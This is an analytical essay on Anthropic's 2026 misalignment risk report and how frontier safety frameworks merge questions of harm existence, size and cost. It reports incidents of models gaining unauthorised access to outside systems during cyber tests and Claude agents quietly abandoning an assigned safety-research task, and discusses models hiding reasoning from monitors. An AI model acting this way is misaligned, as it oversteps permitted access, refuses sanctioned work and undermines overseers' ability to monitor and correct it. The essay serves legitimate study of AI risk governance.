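Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a single computation that a model performs in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave. The computation doesn't have to be observable, so if a model schemed while producing a single fragment of text, that would count even if the text looked harmless.

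Good behaviour therefore can't prove that a model is aligned in this sense. The definition also leaves out honest mistakes. In February, Anthropic included models that damaged safety research "inadvertently", so the August rating covers a narrower risk than the February one. Mowshowitz thinks the narrowing is a mistake, because he sees the break-in at Hugging Face and the events around it mostly as incidental damage by models pursuing other goals.

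Anthropic then sorts misalignment with three more terms:

- It is known if Anthropic has reason to think that misalignment of that form and magnitude probably exists, and otherwise unknown.
- It is severe if it could contribute to one of eight listed pathways, which range from holding back effort on safety research to undermining decisions within major governments.
- It is pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is context-dependent if it needs conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

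Any misalignment that Anthropic considered likely would count as known, so calling unknown misalignment "unlikely" adds little to the definition. Anthropic calls severe pervasive unknown misalignment "very unlikely", which is a stronger claim that needs evidence. Mowshowitz would also like the term "unknown" to separate harms that a company hasn't considered from harms that it believes don't exist.

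He also doubts that the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is useful. A model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, which could be at least as dangerous as pervasive misalignment.

### Nine factors

Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that remains after mitigation. It argues separately that its list of pathways is sufficient (Claim 7) and that the risk from misalignment someone engineers on purpose is low (Claim 8). What remains is misalignment that emerges naturally and does harm through the eight pathways. Anthropic divides this into three kinds and breaks the risk from each into three factors:

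risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

The total is the sum of the three products. Their factors closely match q, S and 1 − r in the formula for the net value of a safeguard. They don't include cost, because Anthropic weighs benefits in a different part of the report.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Share of harm unmitigated |
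|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low in combination with harm (Claim 4) | Also under Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz calls the equations accounting identities, meaning they are true by definition, and doubts that they help when nobody can measure the terms. But the equations show which estimates the argument requires, so readers can see where one is missing.

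Anthropic's argument lacks an estimate of the harm from pervasive misalignment, and the expected loss depends on that harm. If the probability is 0.1% and half of the harm is unmitigated, the expected loss is $500,000 for a harm of $1 billion and $500 million for a harm of $1 trillion. Readers can't tell from "very unlikely" which of these is closer. Anthropic might reply that it doesn't need an estimate, because "severe" already means that the misalignment could contribute to a catastrophe, and Claim 3 makes the product small, but how small still depends on the harm.

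In February, Anthropic did give a rough scale. It was most concerned about sabotage that raised the chance of a transformative global catastrophe by at least 50% in relative terms. If such catastrophes already had an expected cost of $10 billion a year, a 50% increase would add $5 billion. Such an estimate would have filled the gap, though it depends on the existing expected cost, which is also very uncertain.

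Combining likelihood and harm into one estimate is a smaller problem for context-dependent misalignment. The title of Claim 4 refers only to expected harm, but Anthropic supports it with five separate arguments. Four parallel its arguments that pervasive misalignment is unlikely. The fifth, about harm, is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and that current models aren't capable enough to do so. Likelihood and harm are also hard to separate here, because a model might misbehave in one situation in a thousand or one in a billion, and the harm depends on how often that situation arises.

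Still, the single rating makes the claim harder to update. If a new incident shows that context-dependent misalignment is more common than Anthropic thought, a reader can't tell whether the expected harm is still low, because the rating doesn't show how much of the reassurance came from the misalignment being rare and how much from the models' limited capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 4 is probably true of active catastrophic harm but finds the arguments weak, and summarises most of them as "our experience suggests this".

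### The claim that supports the others

Claim 1 is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The main evidence is that the models do badly on tests of concealing their actions and of doing complex reasoning without writing it down. The table leaves out Claim 1 because the claim doesn't estimate any single factor.

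Several of the other claims depend on it:

- Claim 2 counts the harm from misalignment that Anthropic has seen, and assumes that the models aren't hiding something worse.
- Claims 3 and 4 rely on Anthropic having found no severe misalignment in earlier models or in its assessments of the new ones. That is reassuring only if the models couldn't have concealed it.
- Claim 5 relies on a chain of events. A misaligned model would have to try many times, some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then act. A model that could hide its attempts would break the third link.
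- Claim 6, about mitigating pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, also draws on Claim 1.

Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, according to Mowshowitz.

This dependence matters most for Claim 3, which has four supporting arguments. Anthropic concludes from two of them that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely", then combines them into "very unlikely". That is sound if the arguments are independent. Suppose the probability starts at 20% and each argument cuts the odds by a factor of three. Four independent arguments would lower the probability to 0.3%. If the arguments could only fail together, for the same reason, all four would provide little more evidence than one, which would lower the probability only to 7.7%.

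### Multiplying factors that fail together

A shared assumption can also distort the product of two factors. The invented figures below illustrate this for pervasive misalignment, with a 90% chance that Claim 1 is true.

| | Chance | Probability of misalignment | Share of harm unmitigated | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 holds | 90% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Claim 1 fails | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
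| Weighted average | | 0.019 | 0.27 | 0.0108 |

An analyst who estimated each factor separately would get 0.019 and 0.27 and multiply them to get 0.0051. The true value is 0.0108, more than twice as high, because both factors are high in the same circumstances. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.0057.

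The harm might also be worse if Claim 1 fails. If it were three times as large, the true expected harm would be 0.0288 times the ordinary harm, while multiplying the three averages would give 0.0062.

Anthropic's factoring is valid as long as the last factor is the share of harm unmitigated *given that the misalignment exists*. In the example, discovering that a model was pervasively misaligned would raise the chance that Claim 1 is false from 10% to 53%. The last factor should then be 57%, and 0.019 × 0.57 gives the correct 0.0108.

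This is close to Mowshowitz's objection to Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, Anthropic's understanding of its models must already be badly wrong, so he doesn't expect its mitigations to work. Anthropic relies mostly on the misalignment being improbable and says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" in this case, but even that seems optimistic.

More than four-fifths of the risk in the example comes from the 10% chance that Claim 1 fails. If better tests cut that chance to 5%, the estimate would fall from 0.0108 to 0.0064. Making safeguards twice as effective when Claim 1 holds would lower it only to 0.0099. With figures like these, Anthropic should put much of its effort into testing Claim 1.

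### Would Anthropic have noticed?

Even if models can't hide their misbehaviour, it can go unnoticed when nobody looks for it. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic hadn't noticed the problem until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

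*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, which came to light in August. It happened in January, before Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February, and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. These incidents don't refute Claim 1, since the company found them once it searched, but they weaken the inference that there are no problems because the company has seen none.

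Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which is useful evidence against more incidents of the same type. But the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, so the result shows little about whether a model is secretly holding back effort on safety research.

As with repeated tests, a monitor that always misses one kind of behaviour is no more likely to catch it in 30 attempts than in one. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misalignment, so the dangerous kind might not stand out.

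Anthropic also disclosed that its training process had accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to the system that scores their work, which can teach models to hide what monitors look for. The error affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring. Tests that rely on reading this reasoning are therefore weaker evidence for Claim 1.

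Another incident gives mixed evidence about Claim 5. As part of its safety research, Anthropic had asked a group of Claude agents to find new kinds of training data that cause misalignment. One agent became uncomfortable, decided only to refine existing methods, and wrote this in the agents' shared notebook, and others followed. The automated scores looked normal, and staff discovered the change three days later, when they noticed slow progress and read the notebook.

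*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineering blog's commentary, treats this as evidence that a lack of alarms no longer shows that a system is working. That is fair for the automated scores. But Anthropic argues that if models held back effort, people would notice a serious slowdown, and in this case they did. The agents had also written down their reasons, which fits Claim 1. The incident would be more worrying if they hadn't, or if nobody had been following the project's progress.

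### Harms outside the eight pathways

Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7, that threat modelling is sufficient. He considers the list of eight pathways plausible, but Anthropic chose them and then thought about how to deal with each, so success against them is weak evidence about a pathway that nobody anticipated. A fairer test would use pathways that Anthropic hadn't prepared for.

He has a similar doubt about Claim 8. Anthropic argues partly that few people would want to engineer a model to cause a catastrophe. But someone could tamper with a model for a smaller purpose and cause much more damage than they intended.

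Anthropic makes these objections unusually easy to raise. A critic can accept Claim 1, reject Claim 6 and work out what follows, which would be impossible with only a risk rating. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. It included a review of the argument by Claude, which raised a concern that training might have shaped models to do well on the alignment assessment.

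Outside checks of the argument have been limited. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier version, about Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low but found several sub-claims weak. For the August version, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal copy of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but had no independent access to the evidence behind it.

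### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated misalignment risk "very low but not negligible" in February. In April it also rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low", but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating to "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain, although it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating.

The most important of these was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the risk report.

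*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's commentary, calls the new rating "a precautionary bump" that Anthropic didn't think its formal reasoning required. In effect, Anthropic reported lower confidence as a larger risk. That can be a mistake. An analyst who was sure that a risk was 1% and now thinks it is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5% is less certain, but the expected risk is still 1%.

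But when an estimate is close to zero, new doubt usually raises it, because it can rise much further than it can fall. In the invented example, raising the chance that Claim 1 fails from 10% to 20% almost doubles the product, from 0.0108 to 0.0196. Losing confidence in an argument that a risk is very low is therefore a good reason to think the risk is higher. Anthropic also had an unexamined incident involving one of the two models it was rating, so not waiting for the review was sensible.

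The incidents could have changed the estimates in more specific ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published two weeks after the risk report, attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems that the company had already described: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Since those forms of misalignment were already known, the new evidence fit most naturally under Claim 2, about the harm they are likely to cause. The failure to notice the earlier incidents belonged under Claim 5. Readers can't tell from a general increase in uncertainty how much either estimate changed.

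Mowshowitz agrees that the rating should be at least "low" and leans towards "medium", although he thinks near-term catastrophes are still unlikely. He also notes that Anthropic rates engineered misalignment "low" in Claim 8. If the labels mean the same thing throughout, the overall rating can't be "very low", however strong the other claims are. Anthropic could answer that "low" has a looser meaning in a supporting claim than in a final rating, but nobody can check this without definitions of the labels.

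If Anthropic raised the rating as a margin of safety, it mixed an estimate of the risk with a decision about how cautious to be. It could have kept the two separate by reporting the risk if Claim 1 holds, the risk if it fails, and the chance that it fails. In the invented figures, these are 0.002, 0.09 and 20%. A reader who trusted the tests of Claim 1 more than Anthropic did could then replace the 20% with 5% and get an overall risk of 0.0064, while a more sceptical reader could use 50% and get 0.046.

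## Where published safety frameworks merge the three questions

In its August risk report, Anthropic separated the chance of a harm from its size more carefully than its policy requires. A frontier safety framework sets the minimum a developer promises to do, and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all allow the developer to answer the questions of existence, size and cost together.

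Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on 17 April, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reached version 2 on 7 April. OpenAI has both the Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework, which was last updated to version 2 in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

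The table gives the main requirements, with clause numbers in brackets.

| Framework | Whether the harm exists | How large it is | What prevention costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Explain which threats it assesses and publish evidence of what its models can do (3.3) | Analyse the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat (3.3) | Explain whether benefits justify the identified risks (3.3) |
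| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Track harms that are plausible and measurable, among other criteria (2.1), and decide whether a model has reached a threshold (3.3) | Assess the residual risk and "sufficiently minimize" it (4.2) | No estimate, but advisers should keep further steps "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" (4.2) |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Identify "foreseeable and material" risks (2.1) | Estimate severity and probability, except for manipulation (2.2) | No estimate, but safeguards should be "proportionate to the level of risk" (2.3) |
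| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Test whether a model has reached a capability level (1.3.2) | Assess the residual risk, with a safety case at critical levels (1.3.4) | No estimate, but decisions should involve "balancing safety with innovation" (1.3.5) |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Include harms with a plausible pathway that it can simulate (3.2), and test for the abilities involved (4.2) | Reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before deployment (3.3) | No estimate, but some security need only be "commercially practicable" (3.3), and benefits count (4.3) |

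None of the companies promises to publish an estimate of what a safeguard costs. Anthropic comes closest to needing one, because it promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's much better safeguard if it could do so "at comparable (or lower) effort or cost". It would have to estimate the cost of that safeguard to know whether the promise applied.

### Capability thresholds

Safety frameworks usually use a capability threshold to judge both whether a harm exists and how large it is. When a model crosses the threshold, the developer treats a severe harm as possible and as likely or large enough to need stronger safeguards.

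Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a clear example, because a model reaches it by helping people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is $1 billion both for a 2% chance that a model makes possible an attack causing $50 billion in damage and for a certain attack causing $1 billion. A trial with novices might show whether the larger attack is possible, but Google would learn little about the smaller one, which it already considered certain.

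Google considers a model's risk acceptable if testing indicates that the model has reached none of Google's critical levels, because it then "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to a severe harm. But a model can also fall below a level because the tests missed something, and the rule applies equally after weak and strong tests. Google tries to reduce this problem by giving models suitable tools and computing power during tests. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, which help if a model improves between tests but not if it has completely hidden an ability.

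Thresholds can also let cost influence a company's finding about whether a risk exists. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February. Crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

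OpenAI's Preparedness Framework creates a similar incentive not to classify a model as Critical, because that classification requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI still declared Astra Critical, so the incentive didn't prevent the classification in that case. However, OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework. The rewrite is not suspicious in itself, since OpenAI had always expected to update the framework before a model became Critical. But OpenAI decides both whether a model has crossed a threshold and what the company must do if it has.

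Several clauses do separate whether a harm exists from how large it is. OpenAI defines High abilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical abilities as those that create a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector". So High mostly concerns the size of a known danger, while Critical mostly concerns whether a new one becomes possible. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has.

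Meta has a specific rule for cases where it doesn't yet know a model's risk level. It starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that scores below 75% in every category is rated "moderate or lower". The test is fairly sensitive, because a model with only a 13% chance of success on each attempt would reach 75% over ten independent attempts. If a model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and delays deployment until it has run harder tests.

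Meta also treats being unable to estimate the size of a harm as a reason for more caution in some cases. Its highest threshold, also called critical, covers a model that would uniquely enable a threat that Meta can't mitigate. This includes new risks "whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound".

In April, Google added "tracked capability levels" below its critical capability levels. The tracked level for weapons is based on the size of the harm, although the name suggests a list of harms that may not exist. It covers attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm".

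The tracked level for misalignment is about existence. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without more safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google can then accept the risk if it judges either that safeguards have made the remaining risk small enough, which is an answer about size, or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would lead to significant harm, which is an answer about existence. These answers need different evidence, so Google's decisions would be much easier to check if it published which one it relied on.

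### "Sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable"

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, while Google and Meta require the risk to be "acceptable". Both terms combine an estimate of the remaining harm with a decision not to reduce it further.

Suppose two developers each call a risk acceptable, and each could halve it with a filter that costs $15 million a year. Developer A expects a remaining loss of $2 million a year and Developer B expects $20 million, so the filter would prevent less than it costs in both cases, and B rejects it for that reason. If a new design cuts the filter's cost to $5 million, B should install it and A still shouldn't. An outsider who had read only the word "acceptable" couldn't tell which developer needed to reconsider.

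*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI does require staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and to choose a minimum level of effectiveness. This keeps the safeguard's performance separate from the final judgement, but the framework doesn't set the minimum levels or require staff to connect them to an amount of harm.

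In one example from Meta, a model with dangerous biological abilities must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. The model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the attack prompts. Meta says it may require more for riskier models.

An outsider can check the 40%, but can't tell why Meta chose it. A number can leave a tradeoff as unclear as a vague word can. Meta might think the unsafe answers would do little damage, want to avoid blocking legitimate biology, or have no method that does better.

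Meta refers to cost more directly in its security rules. For models at its critical threshold, it promises to protect the weights "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It puts no such limit on security for models one level lower. Meta may only have meant that perfect protection is impossible, but the wording allows cost to limit security where theft would be most dangerous, and readers cannot tell how much cost would be too much.

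Meta's current framework also depends more on the word "acceptable" than its first version did. Meta used to count only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat, and now counts any that could "substantially contribute" to one, so more models should cross its thresholds. But crossing the critical threshold used to mean "Stop" and now means "Develop with Mitigations", so development can continue if Meta judges that the catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

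Google is more open about the downsides of security when it recommends how strongly to protect a model's weights. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, it recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not the stronger levels designed to stop states. It gives two reasons: automated defences and other responses by society could limit the damage after a theft, and stronger security would bring "costs to innovation". For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommends much stronger security even though the downsides may be substantial. Google doesn't quantify the harm or the downsides, but it states both reasons, so a critic can dispute either one separately.

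Anthropic covers the size of a risk and its justification under different headings. Its risk reports must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the identified risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. A report could therefore conclude that a risk is high and that Anthropic is going ahead anyway, which is hard to express in a framework that only requires a judgement on whether the risk is acceptable.

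The clause about benefits covers only "identified" risks, so Anthropic doesn't have to weigh the chance that it has missed one. The clause also leaves out the downsides of individual safeguards.

Anthropic's framework separates the questions but gives them to the same people. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. OpenAI divides the work between two groups but partly merges the questions. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk, and its leadership makes the decision. But the advisers also have to say whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so they make part of the tradeoff before the leadership sees it. The leadership also appoints the advisers and can decide without them.

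### Clauses about competitors

A competitor's behaviour can change how much harm a safeguard prevents. Suppose attackers would do $100 million of damage a year with a developer's unfiltered model, and a filter would prevent $95 million of it. A rival then releases a similar model without a filter, with which the same attackers could do $90 million of damage. The developer's filter now prevents at most $10 million, because the attackers can switch to the rival's model.

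Competitors' actions can reduce how much a safeguard helps, but a developer wouldn't weaken it for that reason alone. It would do so because the safeguard also costs something, such as computing power or lost customers. A clause that lets a developer respond to competitors therefore involves cost, even if it mentions only risk.

Under its marginal-risk clause, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. There are three conditions:

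- OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support this claim.

These conditions are useful, especially the public notice, but they leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. If OpenAI's filter stopped 95% of attacks and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could lower its own to 55% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. It doesn't have to say what it would save by lowering the safeguard.

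Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without a public notice. Whenever its advisers judge whether safeguards are sufficient, their considerations include "the baseline risk from other deployments". A rival with weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering any requirement.

Google applies different baselines at different stages. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold for misuse, it compares the model with a world without generative AI, so a rival's release can't move the threshold. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. Google reasons that if those models are similar and poorly protected, its own release probably adds little risk. It doesn't promise to disclose when it relies on this argument, or to remain safer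 than the rival.

For misalignment and automated research, Google doesn't list rivals' models among the factors that affect its deployment safeguards. This makes sense because a misaligned model inside Google could do damage regardless of what other companies had released. Rivals can still influence how strongly Google protects the weights of these models. Meta has no specific clause that lets it weaken safeguards because a competitor has, although it may review its safeguards as "industry practices evolve".

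Anthropic's position on competitors has changed the most. In 2023, according to Williams and Freund, it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of its policy let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic argues against pausing alone, so since February 2026 it has committed to a lower set of safeguards and promised to go further only in certain cases that depend on its competitors.

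Anthropic's current policy makes reliance on marginal risk more visible. If Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole poses a high absolute risk and uses marginal risk as part of its case for going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe the benefits of continuing. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

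Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had kept both its old promise to pause and the exception for competitors, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The extra approvals reduce this incentive but create a smaller one to describe the role of marginal risk as minor. Anthropic also decides whether the industry's absolute risk is high enough to require the extra analysis. But it has to report the absolute risk either way, so readers should be able to see the level of risk before any comparison with competitors.

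### Harms that nobody can measure yet

OpenAI includes a harm among its main categories only if it can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Meta has no separate rule about measurement, but it requires a pathway to the harm with at least one threat scenario that it can simulate. Such rules make practical sense because a threshold is little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

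OpenAI still plans work on the harms that its rule leaves out. Its list of "Research Categories" includes models that carry out long attacks without human direction, copy themselves, underperform on tests or undermine their safeguards. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these categories, and to publish summaries where feasible. It also lists possible precautions, such as using a conservative upper estimate of a model's true ability if the model may be underperforming on purpose.

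OpenAI's Research Categories get less protection than its main categories because they have no thresholds that automatically require safeguards. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why this matters. It was close to "long-range autonomy", which OpenAI had listed as a Research Category in 2025. OpenAI had correctly identified a danger but had not considered the threat model mature enough for the main list.

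Meta has a similar section on emerging outcomes, which it says may be catastrophic and need investigation now, although ways of testing for them are not yet mature enough. They include AI systems that people have come to depend on too much to supervise, models that escape containment, and the control of drones or power grids. Meta sketches a first test for drone control. If a model can't write software to fly a simulated drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture in a house, Meta might rule out that it could do so with a real drone. This is one of the clearest cases of a company saying that it doesn't yet know whether a harm exists and explaining how it might find out.

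Meta also promises periodic workshops with experts to look for catastrophic outcomes that aren't on its list, and to design tests for any it finds. This is a stronger commitment to search than the very low scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest. But Meta doesn't say how often it will hold the workshops or promise to publish the findings.

Both companies are less clear about nuclear weapons. Meta writes that the main obstacle for an attacker is getting the materials, which suggests that AI adds little danger. It also writes that the study of the risk is at an early stage, which suggests that nobody knows how much danger AI adds. OpenAI also mentions the difficulty of getting materials, and says that outsiders can't fully study the subject without classified information. Both companies left this harm off their main lists, and a reader can't tell how much that was because they think the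 danger is small and how much because they can't measure it.

Companies treat manipulation of the public differently in their frameworks. Google gives it a critical threshold but labels the threshold exploratory. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it didn't fit the criteria for severe harm, then included manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework, where it plans to rely mainly on monitoring after release. Meta doesn't list it among its main or emerging categories. These companies are looking at much the same evidence, so most of the difference probably comes from their rules about what to include.

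### The European steps

The EU's Code of Practice separates identifying a risk, analyzing it, and deciding whether to accept it. OpenAI follows these steps in its Frontier Governance Framework.

The steps don't match the questions of existence, size and cost, although they look similar. In the identification step, OpenAI decides which harms to consider, such as cyberattacks that its models might enable. A harm on that list may still not exist for a particular model. During the analysis, OpenAI tests the model's abilities to find out whether the harm exists, and estimates its probability and severity. Existence and size therefore both belong mainly to the analysis.

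Google's own process separates the questions better. Google first assesses the risk a model would pose without safeguards, including whether the model has the necessary abilities, and then how much risk remains with safeguards in place.

None of the European steps is specifically about cost. In OpenAI's version, cost could most easily affect the acceptance step, where the company decides what level of risk is acceptable, what safety margin is "appropriate" and which safeguards are "proportionate to the level of risk". It could also have an effect earlier, because OpenAI estimates risks with its tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so an expensive study might never happen.

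Once OpenAI has set the acceptable level of risk, it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above that level without more safeguards, whatever the benefits. Anthropic's risk-benefit determination, by contrast, could justify a risk that the company openly calls high. OpenAI's rule may not be stricter in practice, because that depends on where the company sets the level, and it can take cost into account when setting it without telling anyone.

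OpenAI also has to record why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This record would be a natural place to mention cost. If OpenAI accepted a risk because a better filter was too expensive, a fall in the filter's price would be one of those conditions.

### Are vague terms honest?

Developers have a serious defence of this wording. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It tried listing the safeguards for future models in advance and found this "overly rigid". Google admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. A precise rule would suggest knowledge that nobody has, and a company might keep following it after it stopped making sense.

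Anthropic's threshold for automated research supports this defence. The company rewrote it in February 2026 and revised it in April and July. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI is speeding up research dramatically but other factors are slowing progress by just as much. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and outsiders have no reason to think they would have got it right the first time.

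Williams and Freund were unhappy at first that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but concluded that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

A vague term like "acceptable" could mean that a company doesn't know how to reduce a risk, or that it knows how but has decided it would have to give up too much. Better research would help in the first case, while in the second the people exposed to the risk might reasonably want a say in the decision. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still largely reports on itself.

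I think the reply is right, because the defence justifies being imprecise but not merging the questions. A developer that can't put a number on anything can still write one sentence about each question: "We don't know whether the model could guide a beginner. If it could, we think the harm would be severe. We have not added a stricter filter because it would block too much vaccine research." This doesn't require better science, and Google already does something similar when it explains its security recommendations.

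Companies may also avoid such sentences because a written statement that a safeguard was too expensive would look terrible after a disaster and might help someone sue. The word "acceptable" is much safer for the company. A promise to publish the reasons might therefore fail unless regulators required every developer to publish them.

Outside reviewers could help separate the three questions in the meantime, since they can see material that a company won't publish. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must comment on whether the report contains enough information and on the quality of its reasoning. Anthropic could also ask them whether it accepted each risk because it believed the harm was unlikely, believed it was small, or believed preventing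 it would have meant giving up too much.
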